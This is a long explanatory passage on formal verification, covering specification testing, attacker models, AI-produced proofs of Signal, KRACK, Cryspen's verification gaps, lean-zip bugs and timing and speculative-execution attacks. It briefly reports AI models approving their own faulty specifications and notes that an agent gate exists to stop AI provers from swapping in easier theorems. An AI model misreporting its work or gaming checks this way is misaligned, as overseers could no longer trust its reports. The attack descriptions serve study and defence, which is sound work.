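The example is more useful as a warning about default values. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0. Suppose the pump's specification limits the average dose per hour, and the program counts only completed hours. During the first hour the count is 0, so the average is also 0, however much of the drug the pump has delivered. The pump could give a fatal dose in that hour without violating the specification. A careful reader could catch this by checking what each operation returns when its usual conditions don't hold.

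Translation also fails in more ordinary ways. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as translated, but a reader quoted by Bastounis and colleagues couldn't find a single translated statement without a fatal error. All the code had compiled, but people who knew the subject found the problems quickly.

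### Ways to test a specification

The most direct test is to **run the specification on examples**. Agarwal and colleagues turned 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces into specification-writing tasks. They extended Verus to run specifications as programs, then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the bad cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs.

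The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex passed on 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. Tests therefore need to include invalid inputs and incorrect outputs as well. GPT-5.3 Codex had solved 153 of 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification, so being able to write a program doesn't guarantee being able to specify it. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it to review its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

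*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar approach in Dafny. The researchers compared AI-written contracts for 110 programs with manual solutions and found four contracts whose preconditions were too weak or postconditions too strong. They then added examples that the verifier should reject and sent any it wrongly accepted back to Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all four contracts.

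Examples can miss any mistake that they don't trigger. Wang and colleagues made 943 small, deliberate changes to good contracts, and their test cases detected 82% of them. Among the changes that weakened a postcondition, the tests detected 334 of 415. One missed change deleted the condition that a number N be positive, so the contract allowed N = 0. The tests missed this because every invalid input in them also broke another condition, that a list have length N, so the contract still rejected them all.

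**Mutating the program** tests whether a specification can tell a good program from a slightly damaged one. We make small changes to a correct program and see which versions still verify. For the dose limiter:

| Change to the program | Original contract | Exact contract |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 for a request already in range | Accepts | Rejects |
| Returns the cap for a request below 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
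| Returns a request above the cap unchanged | Rejects | Rejects |
| Tests "at least the cap" instead of "above the cap" | Accepts | Accepts |

The first two rows show the weakness of the original contract. The last change doesn't affect the result, because a request equal to the cap produces the same dose either way, so no contract should reject it. Harmless changes like this make a low score hard to interpret.

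*Spec-Harness* (2026) applies a score of this kind to a function that switches a letter's case. An AI-written postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some capital, so "a" could become "Q". It scored 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact postcondition and 0.09 for an empty one. The empty postcondition scored above zero because the verifier couldn't complete an unrelated check on one of the damaged programs. The score ranks the three correctly, but it doesn't show what to fix. Mutation also can't reveal a mistake that the original program and the specification share.

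**Proving sanity theorems** means deriving consequences that should follow from the specification. For the pump, one theorem is that if the cap is 5 and the request is 3, the dose must be 3. This follows from the exact contract but not from the original one. A more general theorem is that any two doses allowed for the same request and cap are equal. Another useful theorem is that at least one input satisfies the precondition. Trying to prove it would have exposed the impossible assumption 3^x = 5.

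Unlike a set of examples, a sanity theorem can cover every input, but someone has to think of the right theorem. For example, the faulty cipher specification might allow exactly one output for each input and still describe decryption instead of encryption. A theorem about uniqueness would not reveal this error, but one known example of an encrypted word would.

**Comparing independent specifications** can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. We could also specify the dose as "the number from 0 to the cap that is closest to the request". This is equivalent to the exact contract, but looks so different that someone would be unlikely to make the same mistake in both. If the proof of equivalence fails, the part that fails suggests where to look. Wang and colleagues used such failures to select 61 suspicious reference contracts, and 36 of them appeared to have defects. Restoring a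 missing guarantee to one reference made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 contracts that had differed from it.

The second specification should come from the requirements, not from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested what happens when a model writes a specification for a program that contains a bug. In over half of the cases where the verifier accepted the faulty program under the new specification, the bug had led the model to specify the wrong behaviour (82% for GPT-5.5). In the other cases, the specification was merely too weak.

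Even separate authors can make the same mistake. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 and Kimi wrote three specifications that reproduced an error in a reference they hadn't seen. Agreement between specifications also can't show what the user wanted if the English description is ambiguous. Both specifications of the pump's dose allow the maximum dose when a nurse types 5000 by mistake.

**Expert reading** is the only one of these methods that can settle that kind of question, because the answer depends on how hospitals use pumps. But experts overlook things too. People wrote CLEVER's references, and half of them were arguably wrong, often because of a missing bracket or a misused "and". Examples and sanity theorems are good at finding such slips, so it makes sense to run them first and let the expert concentrate on whether the specification describes the right behaviour. Expert reading is much easier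 when specifications are short and use familiar definitions. A pharmacist could discuss the pump's three postconditions in a few minutes once somebody had put them into English, whereas checking 5,600 lines of definitions in group theory is a research project.

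## What can a proof say about an attacker?

The dose limiter's contract never mentions an attacker, but it covers one, because it holds for every request. This also works for a series of requests. Suppose the pump must never deliver more than 2,000 units in an hour. The theorem would be

> for every sequence of requests, sent at any times: the pump delivers at most 2,000 units in any hour

The theorem also covers an attacker who chooses each request after seeing how the pump responded to the last one, because any strategy produces some sequence of requests.

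Secrecy is harder to state. Suppose a nurse's tablet sends commands to the pump by radio, encrypted with a 128-bit key. "No attacker can find the key" is false, because an attacker could guess it by chance. Cryptographers deal with this in two ways. The *symbolic model* excludes guessing, while the *computational model* allows it but limits the probability that it works.

### The symbolic model

In this model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in the early 1980s, messages are expressions instead of strings of bits. For example, enc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k. The attacker controls the network, and can read, block, delay, replay and send messages. They can also compute new messages, but only by fixed rules such as these:

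- From enc(m, k) and k, get m.
- From m and k, get enc(m, k).
- From a pair of messages, get either one.

No rule gets m out of enc(m, k) without k, so encryption is perfect by definition. A value s is secret if

> for every sequence of steps the attacker can take: s is not among the things the attacker knows at the end

Suppose the tablet and the pump share a key k. The tablet makes up a new session key s and sends enc(s, k). The attacker could extract s from this message only by using the first rule, which requires k, and neither device ever sends k. The attacker therefore can't learn s, however many steps they take.

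Now suppose a programmer adds error messages. When the pump decrypts a message and doesn't recognise the contents as a command, it replies "unknown command" and repeats the contents. The attacker records enc(s, k) and later sends it to the pump as if it were a command. The pump decrypts it, finds no such command, and sends s back unencrypted. The attacker now has the session key, even though the encryption is still perfect. Tools such as Tamarin, which analyses protocols in this model, can search for attacks like this or prove that there are none.

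This definition of secrecy works well for keys but less well for a dose, because the attacker already knows the number 50 and doesn't need to derive it. We want to know whether they can tell that the tablet sent 50 rather than 10.

### The computational model

Here messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any algorithm that finishes within a time limit. Secrecy is defined by a game. The attacker names two messages of the same length, such as "50" and "10". A fair coin decides which of them the tablet encrypts. The attacker sees the encrypted message and guesses which one it was. Blind guessing is right half the time, so we measure how far an attacker A departs from that:

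> advantage of A = |(probability that A guesses right) − 1/2|

A secrecy theorem then has the form

> for every attacker A that takes at most t steps: advantage of A ≤ ε

The bound ε depends on t. An attacker who tries 2^60 different 128-bit keys finds the right one with probability 2^−68, so ε can't be 0, but it can be extremely small.

The simplest example is a one-bit message m, which is 0 for "stop" or 1 for "start". Let k be a random bit that both devices have. The tablet sends c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. So c equals k if m is 0 and the opposite of k if m is 1. Either way, c is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the attacker learns nothing about m from it. The attacker's advantage is exactly 0, even with unlimited computing power.

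This fails if the tablet uses k for two commands. The attacker can compute

> c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

because k cancels, and this reveals whether the two commands were the same.

Sharing a new random bit for every bit of every message is impractical, so real ciphers often stretch a short key into a long stream of bits that looks random. Nobody knows how to prove that such a stream is unpredictable. Cryptographers assume it is, and prove that any attacker who breaks the encryption could also predict the stream.

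Suppose an attacker A guesses right with probability 1/2 + δ when the tablet uses a stretched key. We can use A to build an algorithm B that tells stretched streams from truly random ones. B receives a stream, tosses a coin to pick one of A's two messages, encrypts it with the stream, and outputs "stretched" if A guesses the message correctly. When the stream is truly random, A is right half the time, as in the one-bit example. A is right with probability 1/2 + δ when the stream is stretched, so B outputs "stretched" more often for stretched streams, by exactly δ. If no fast algorithm can tell the streams apart, δ must be tiny.

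| | Symbolic model | Computational model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Expressions | Strings of bits |
| Attacker | Any sequence of permitted steps | Any algorithm within a time limit |
| Conclusion | The attacker never succeeds | The attacker's advantage is tiny |
| Assumption | Cryptography is perfect | Certain problems are hard to solve |

Symbolic proofs are easier to automate, but they miss attacks that use a weakness in the cryptography itself. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually harder to produce.

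### What the Signal protocol promises

Chaudhuri and colleagues used both models in their work on Signal. Their system, AlphaProof Code, proved security properties of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption.

A Signal conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH, which gives two phones a shared secret even if one of them is offline. PQXDH combines a conventional key exchange with a second method designed to resist quantum computers. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys.

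Part of the ratchet is a chain of keys K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. The phone computes each key from the previous one with a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, then deletes the old key. A thief who copies K₃ can't work back to K₁, so earlier messages stay secret, but can still compute K₄. The phones therefore regularly exchange new random material and mix it into the chain, and a thief who doesn't have this material can't compute the later keys.

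Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four kinds of property:

- *Handshake secrecy*: the attacker can't learn the secret that the handshake creates.
- *Authentication*: if a phone accepts a message as coming from the owner of a certain key, that owner sent it.
- *Forward secrecy*: stealing a phone's current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after a theft, new messages become secret again once the phones have mixed in new material.

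The last two make sense only if the attacker in the theorem can steal keys. The theorem must then leave out thefts that no protocol could survive. In simplified form, post-compromise security is

> for every attacker who steals a phone's keys and then lets the phones exchange new material without interfering: messages sent after the exchange are secret

The statement would be false without the condition about interfering, because a thief with all of a phone's keys can impersonate the phone during the exchange and remain in the conversation.

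### How AlphaProof Code produced the proofs

*Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) reports that five specialists directed the AI agents and that the project took four weeks. The specialists began with the specifications. People set the security requirements, and an agent based on Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 helped turn them into Lean. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's announcement that human experts reviewed every specification.

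The theorems also need a mathematical description of the processor. AlphaProof Code includes one for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. It defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. For example, `add x0, x1, x2` sets register x0 to the sum of x1 and x2, modulo 2^64. One can work out what a program does by applying these definitions one instruction at a time.

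A team of Gemini agents then wrote the proofs without human help. A gate accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. As with Comparator, this prevented an agent from replacing the theorem with an easier one.

The verified program has about 140,000 machine instructions and 6.5 million lines of proof, or about 46 lines per instruction. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which is 0.4% of the length of the proofs but nearly five times the length of the group-theory definitions in Axiom's proof.

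The agents also audited the development and marked about 1% of it for human review. This is a sensible way to direct experts' attention, but nobody should rely on the agents to decide what needs review. Lean can list every definition a theorem's statement depends on, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

The team hasn't said what the computing cost. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports Google's statement that the method needs a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri's view that it is still far from covering all the world's software.

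### From the protocol to the machine code

Most proofs about protocols like Signal cover only the design, which specifies what each phone should send and check. A programmer can still forget one of the checks. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They used the standard Rust compiler to compile libsignal version 0.105.4 and the library for the quantum-resistant part of the ratchet. Their theorems are about the resulting executable, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

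To connect the two levels, a proof needs an argument of roughly this shape:

> 1. Whatever bytes arrive, the machine code responds exactly as the protocol model prescribes, given the same random numbers.
> 2. No attacker can learn a secret message from the protocol model's responses.
>
> Therefore, no attacker can learn a secret message from the machine code's responses.

The first step turns any attack on the code into an attack on the model, and the second rules out attacks on the model. Coding errors show up in the first step. Suppose the model accepts a message only if all 32 bytes of an authentication code are right, but the compiled loop compares only 31. The compiled code would then accept some messages that the model rejects, so nobody could prove the first step.

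A proof covers only the behaviour that its formal model describes. If the model doesn't represent time, for example, the proof can't rule out that the program's timing reveals part of a key.

Antipov reports that by writing out every step, the team also found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, the procedure that the Triple Ratchet developed from. None of them was a fault in Signal's current code.

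A separate project, Signal Shot, starts from the source code instead. According to the Lean presentation, it is a joint effort by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation. It translates the Rust code with Aeneas. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation give an example of the small theorems this requires. An elliptic-curve arithmetic library, written for speed, stores each large number as five 64-bit numbers. One theorem states that a function's output equals its input modulo a certain prime, which is hard to see by reading the code.

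### Putting two old bugs back

To test AlphaProof Code, the team reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago into a separate copy of the code. According to Antipov, one caused the program to save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered program was insecure.

Failing to find a proof of security would have been much weaker evidence, because a prover can fail on a correct program. A proof of insecurity establishes the opposite of the original theorem:

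> there is an attacker who succeeds

This is also good evidence that the specifications aren't vacuous, because nobody could prove that a program violated a specification that every program meets. The test resembles the mutation tests in the last section, except that it used real mistakes. But there were only two, and the team already knew about them, so we can't tell from this test how many other kinds of mistake the specifications would miss.

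The proofs turned up no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they covered.

### What the Signal theorems leave out

The verified program is a small command-line tool built around libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the tool covers one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole library. Chaudhuri and colleagues didn't verify the phone apps, and they expect the results to apply to the phone apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged.

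They list several other exclusions. The examples in the second column show why these matter:

| Outside the theorems | An attack they don't rule out |
|---|---|
| Key generation | Predicting a key because the phone's random numbers were poor |
| Use on several devices | Linking the attacker's device to somebody's account |
| Group chats | Adding an extra member to a group |
| Side channels | Learning about a key from timing or power use |
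| The cryptographic building blocks | Breaking one of them with new mathematics |

Some of these attacks are easier than breaking a key exchange. Antipov notes that people have already described a way to add an outsider's device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography.

The authentication theorem shows that a message came from the owner of a key, but not that the key belongs to your friend. If an attacker gets your phone to use the attacker's key under your friend's name, every message will be correctly authenticated as the attacker's. Signal added an automatic check for this in August 2026, but the proofs don't cover that check.

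The theorem also has to cover attackers with quantum computers. "Every efficient algorithm" usually means every algorithm that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could break the conventional part of Signal's handshake. An attacker could record messages now and decrypt them when such a machine exists. Some of the new proofs allow for a quantum attacker, but Antipov says they don't fully establish security against one.

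The theorems also don't apply to WhatsApp, which uses a version of the same protocol, although at least one headline said the analysis had proved WhatsApp's encryption secure. Antipov cites independent 2026 research that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp's web version.

### KRACK, an attack that contradicted no theorem

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had already proved that WPA2's main handshake was secure.

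The handshake has four messages. A device and the access point it connects to by radio exchange random numbers and use them to compute a session key. In the third message, the access point tells the device to install the key, which means to start encrypting with it. The device confirms with the fourth.

Radio messages often get lost, so if the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. Many devices that received the third message again reinstalled the same key, which reset the counter that numbers their packets. WPA2 encrypts each packet with a stream of bits made from the key and the packet's number, so after the reset these devices produced the same streams again.

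The attacker only had to block the fourth message and wait. As in the one-bit example, combining two packets encrypted with the same stream cancels the stream. If the attacker knew the contents of one packet, they could read the other.

Some Android phones were even more vulnerable. The Wi-Fi standard suggests erasing the key from memory once the device has installed it. When these phones installed the key again, they installed the zeros that had replaced it, and the attacker could decrypt everything.

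The reset also affected the counter that devices use to reject old packets. Suppose the infusion pump used such a network and its own software had no protection against repeated commands. An attacker could record one encrypted command to give a dose, trigger the reset, and send the command again, and each dose would still be within the cap.

Vanhoef's white paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that the attack didn't contradict the earlier proofs. Those proofs established that the session key stays private and that each side of the handshake is who it claims to be. Both remained true during the attack, but the proofs didn't model when a device installs the key.

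For attacks like this, *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses Tamarin to examine whether the attacked system violates a required property or the required properties are insufficient. For KRACK, the properties in the earlier proofs were insufficient. The gap can be described as a missing precondition, because the encryption is secure only if no packet number is ever repeated with the same key. The handshake's theorem guaranteed a private key, but nobody had proved that the rest of the system would keep the numbers from repeating.

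Encryption in a symbolic model is perfect, so an attacker who sees two messages encrypted with the same key and number has no rule for getting anything out of them. Adding key installation to such a model would therefore not have been enough. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, modelled how the handshakes, a power-saving mode and data encryption affect each other, and also let the attacker exploit repeated numbers. Its model was the first detailed enough to reveal KRACK. The attacks appeared when the countermeasures were left out, but with certain countermeasures in place, the researchers could prove that neither these attacks nor a much larger class of others would work.

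That analysis took about 12 person-months. Much of the time went into understanding the standard, which is more than 3,000 pages long. The researchers also had to give Tamarin many intermediate statements so that it could complete the proofs. AI can now do a lot of the proving, but somebody still has to decide which parts of the standard to model.

The Signal proofs are less prone to this kind of omission. They cover the secrecy of messages as well as keys, and they start from the program that handles those messages, so the model can't leave out a step that the program performs. The bug that saved an insecure session state was a fault in key handling, much like KRACK, and a proof about the design alone could easily have missed it. But Chaudhuri and colleagues also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. Unless their assumptions include the conditions for using each block,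 the proofs could miss the same kind of mistake that made KRACK possible.

"Secure against every attacker" therefore means secure against every attacker that fits the model. The claim holds for all of them, however clever they are and even if nobody has thought of their method. It guarantees nothing against an attacker, even a clumsy one, who does something the model leaves out. Lean can check whether a proof covers every attacker in the model, but not whether the model includes everything a real attacker can do.

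## Why does verified software still get broken?

When verified software fails, the proof is usually still valid. The fault may lie in code that the proof doesn't cover, in a wrong specification or assumption, in the trusted base, or in the hardware, which sometimes behaves in ways that no program instructed it to.

This was clear before AI systems wrote proofs on any scale. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data, and a machine-checked proof is meant to guarantee that the copies stay consistent. In more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs:

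| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request |
| Disk code | 3 | A crash at the wrong moment lost data |
| Resource limits | 3 | A message too large for one network packet crashed a server |
| Specification | 2 | A test compared the wrong value and always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools reported success after the solver had crashed |

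Almost all of the first eleven bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk. One was in a verified function that listed the requests a slow server had missed. The function called itself once per request and ran out of memory when there were more than 500,000. The proof was correct about what the function returned, but it assumed unlimited memory.

Two mistakes together caused the tool failure. IronFleet's build tool ran Dafny on each file and read the output, but it stopped after Dafny's error count. If the solver crashed, Dafny left the crash out of that count and reported it in a second message, which the build tool never read. IronFleet's package also contained mismatched library files that made the solver crash, so every program passed, even one that asserted something false.

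### Code outside the verification boundary

The best-documented recent case involves libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Projects at Google and Signal use them. Libcrux provides basic operations such as encryption and signatures, and hpke-rs combines such operations to encrypt messages to the owner of a public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification did not catch, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells audits of cryptographic code.

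One of the most serious flaws was in a counter in hpke-rs. The library encrypts each message with a key and a number from this counter, and it must never use the same number twice with the same key. KRACK exploited this kind of reuse in Wi-Fi. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the counter had 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion messages, but the code checked for overflow at a limit close to 2^96, which the counter could never reach. In the builds that users run, the counter silently returned to 0. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, an attacker could then learn about the contents of messages and forge new ones. A server that sent 1,000 messages a second with one key would reach this point after about 50 days, though a phone probably never would.

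Hpke-rs also omitted a check that its standard requires. In the X25519 key exchange, each side combines its own private key with the other side's public key, and both get the same secret. A few public keys make the result zero, whatever the private key is. Programs must stop when this happens, but hpke-rs carried on, so an attacker who supplied such a key could predict the secret.

Unverified code can also defeat the protections in verified code. Libcrux's verified decryption function correctly returned an error if someone had tampered with a message, but an unverified wrapper responded to the error by crashing the program, so one malformed message could stop a process. The correct line was already in the file, but a programmer had disabled it. Another fault, a byte-order error, made Signal's quantum-resistant ratchet fail to decrypt real messages.

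Two of the nine faults were in the code that verifies ML-DSA signatures, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) gives the figures for one. At the lowest security level, every number in a signature must be smaller than 130,994. The signing code used this limit, but the verifying code used a doubled constant, which made its limit 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A malicious signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and correct programs rejected. Cryspen fixed both faults in March 2026.

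Kobeissi then looked at Cryspen's software for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports that Bertie, a TLS program used in verification research, never checked whether a certificate belonged to the server it was contacting, so any attacker could present a home-made certificate for any website. As with Signal's authentication theorem, a proof that the other side holds a certain key doesn't establish whose key it is.

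A second TLS project rejected about 75% of valid signatures of a common type. Each signature contains two numbers, and the code expected each to be 32 bytes long. The format adds an extra byte to about half of these numbers, so both are the expected length in only about a quarter of signatures. Connecting to a handful of ordinary websites would have exposed the bug.

### Proofs that nobody had run

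The four remaining vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. One concerned ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a key. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3328 and shrinks some of them to d bits to save space. To turn a shrunken number y back into a full-sized one, the standard prescribes

> 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number

A program can round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the fraction. Here the divisor is 2^d, so the amount to add is 2^(d−1). Cryspen's specification added 1664, which is the right amount for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3329. For d = 1, this gives:

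| y | Standard | Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1665 | 2496 |

The specification disagrees with the standard on every input for four of the five values of d in use. For the fifth, d = 11, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, although Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* says they disagree on every input for all five values.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so anyone who tried to prove that it met this specification would have failed, and would probably have found the mistake. But the build *admitted* the module, which means that the verifier accepted its proofs without checking them. Developers do this when a proof is unfinished or takes too long to check. Cryspen uses F*, an automated program verifier that relies on Z3, as Dafny does.

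A second specification error, a missing step in encryption, survived for the same reason. A false lemma, that numbers from 0 to 4095 fit in a single bit, also survived for that reason. Its module was on a list of slow modules that the build accepted by default without checking their proofs, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that ever turned on the full check. Cryspen's status file listed the module as fully verified, although a comment in the module's source file contradicted this.

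The only available figure for how much of the code had machine-checked proofs is second-hand. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post about the dispute, 58.4% of the ML-KEM code that users run had such proofs, and none of the version written for the fast vector instructions of 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones, had them.

The fourth error would have survived even a full check. A specification for some fast Intel instructions defined the product of x and y as x × x. The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and had the solver use unproved axioms instead, which describe multiplication correctly. The definition and the axioms contradict each other, since for x = 3 and y = 2 the definition gives 9 and the axioms give 6.

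Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct. This is possible in principle, because anything follows from a contradiction. But the correct axioms don't contradict each other, so ordinary proofs that use only those axioms may well be right. The running program was unaffected because it uses the processor's own multiplication.

### Cryspen's reply

A week after the first findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), responded on the company's behalf in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He says that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the repositories document which ones those are, and that users must also trust F*, the Rust compiler, system libraries, and hax, the tool that translates Rust into F*. Libcrux was still a pre-release version.

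He acknowledges two bugs, both in unverified code, and says he introduced one of them. That bug was in a substitute for an instruction that some ARM processors lack, and it made libcrux generate different keys from the same input on different machines. He doesn't mention hpke-rs or its counter in his post.

Bhargavan also describes the record of HACL*, an older library that he helped build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote and verified 245,000 lines of F*, which a compiler turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in how it handled byte order on platforms that the team hadn't tested. So most of the known bugs came from about 1% of the code. Bhargavan doesn't give a total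 number of bugs, and this is the developers' own account, but it matches what Fonseca and colleagues found.

Bhargavan writes that all the code must pass verification before Cryspen merges any proposed change. The build files that Symbolic Software quotes contradict this, at least for the slow modules.

Bhargavan says no one has found bugs in the verified code, while Kobeissi counts four. None of the four made the running program compute a wrong result, so Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "code" means only the Rust. But Cryspen had presented at least some of the affected modules as verified, and a user who relied on the status file would have trusted proofs that no computer had checked.

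A third dispute is about credit. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and then used its fixes without credit. However, Cryspen's 12 February notice in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs.

Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon Web Services' verified cryptography. According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of his paper, Amazon handles them better by claiming to have verified only parts of its library, checking the proofs after every change, and keeping a machine-readable record of what it has verified on which platforms. Slides from AWS (2026) describe a file that covers whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

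Honest labelling of which parts of a library are verified helps users and auditors know where to look for bugs, but it doesn't remove bugs from the other parts. For example, in 2026 the security company AISLE reported that one Amazon function for checking messages with several signers validated only the last signer's certificate chain.

Kobeissi's method for auditing such claims needs only a text editor and a command line. The auditor checks which modules the build admits (accepts without proof), compares the constants in the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs actually reach the solver, and checks whether the documentation matches these findings.

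### A fault beneath the proofs

Lean-zip is the Lean version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified. Its main theorem in April 2026 was

> for every sequence of bytes shorter than 1 GiB and every compression level: decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This proof covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced itself, not damaged or malicious files given to the decompressor. It would hold even for a compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged. The project has other proofs about the compression format, but none about the code that opens ZIP archives. By June, a presentation from Lean showed a version that replaced the 1 GiB bound with an output limit that the caller chooses.

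The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip over a weekend. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that generate huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but they found two bugs in code that the proofs don't cover.

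The first was in the archive code, which no theorem covered. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. Lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the archive, so a 156-byte archive that listed a file of several exabytes could crash the program. The standard `unzip` program does make this check.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base for every compiled Lean program. When a program requests space for an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If the request is close to 2^64, the limit for a 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program can write far more data than they can hold. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. A proof in Lean can't reveal it, because the logic treats an array as a mathematical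 list that takes up no memory.

A false assumption about outside code can undermine a valid proof, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) show in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. In Rocq, a developer can state as an axiom that an outside function returns at least 3, then connect it to a function that returns 0. The developer can then prove in Rocq that a test for "at least 3" always succeeds, but the compiled program will fail it. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, deals with this risk by having no axioms about how its unverified outside functions behave. It calls such functions to decide, for example, which values to keep in the processor's registers, and verified code can check their answers.

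### What the usual machine model leaves out

In most proofs about programs, the model of the machine describes only how each instruction changes registers and memory. Real processors also take time, use power, run instructions before it is known whether they are needed, and occasionally lose data. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for some verified arithmetic code lists timing, speculative behaviour, caches, power leakage, hardware faults and processor design errors among the things the code's theorem doesn't cover.

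**Timing** can reveal a secret even if every answer is correct. Suppose the infusion pump checks a 32-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. We could prove that it accepts only the right code, but the check still takes slightly longer when more of the first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure the difference precisely can find each byte in at most 256 attempts, so the whole code takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts instead of up to 2^256. Noise in the measurements increases the number, but the attack can still be practical.

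The usual defence is *constant-time* code, in which secrets don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. To prove this, we extend the model so that each run also produces a trace of those instructions and addresses:

> for every public input p and any two secrets k₁ and k₂: trace(p, k₁) = trace(p, k₂)

The trace has to include everything that affects timing. Many implementations of Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, had a flaw called KyberSlash. They divided numbers that depended on a secret, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers. A trace that records only instructions and addresses would miss that difference in timing. Kudelski Security's *The KyberSlash vulnerability and the crystals-go library* names Bhargavan among the researchers who discovered the flaw.

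Compilers can also turn constant-time source code into machine code that branches on a secret, so Bhargavan says Cryspen doesn't guarantee that compiled programs resist timing attacks. Proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler. Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptographic library that language models wrote in assembly, comes with Lean proofs that its code is correct and constant-time on six processor families. Language models also wrote the processor models and specifications, which people reviewed.

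**Speculative execution** breaks a different assumption, that a processor runs only the instructions on the path the program takes. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and continues before the condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. For example, if a program checks that i is less than a list's length before reading entry i, it never reads past the end in the usual model. But a real processor may predict that the check will pass, read a secret stored after the list, and use the secret to choose another address to load. It then discards the results, but the data from the second address stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can time later reads to find out which address was loaded and learn about the secret from it. Researchers published this attack, Spectre, in 2018. A proof can rule it out only if its model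 includes the instructions whose results the processor discards.

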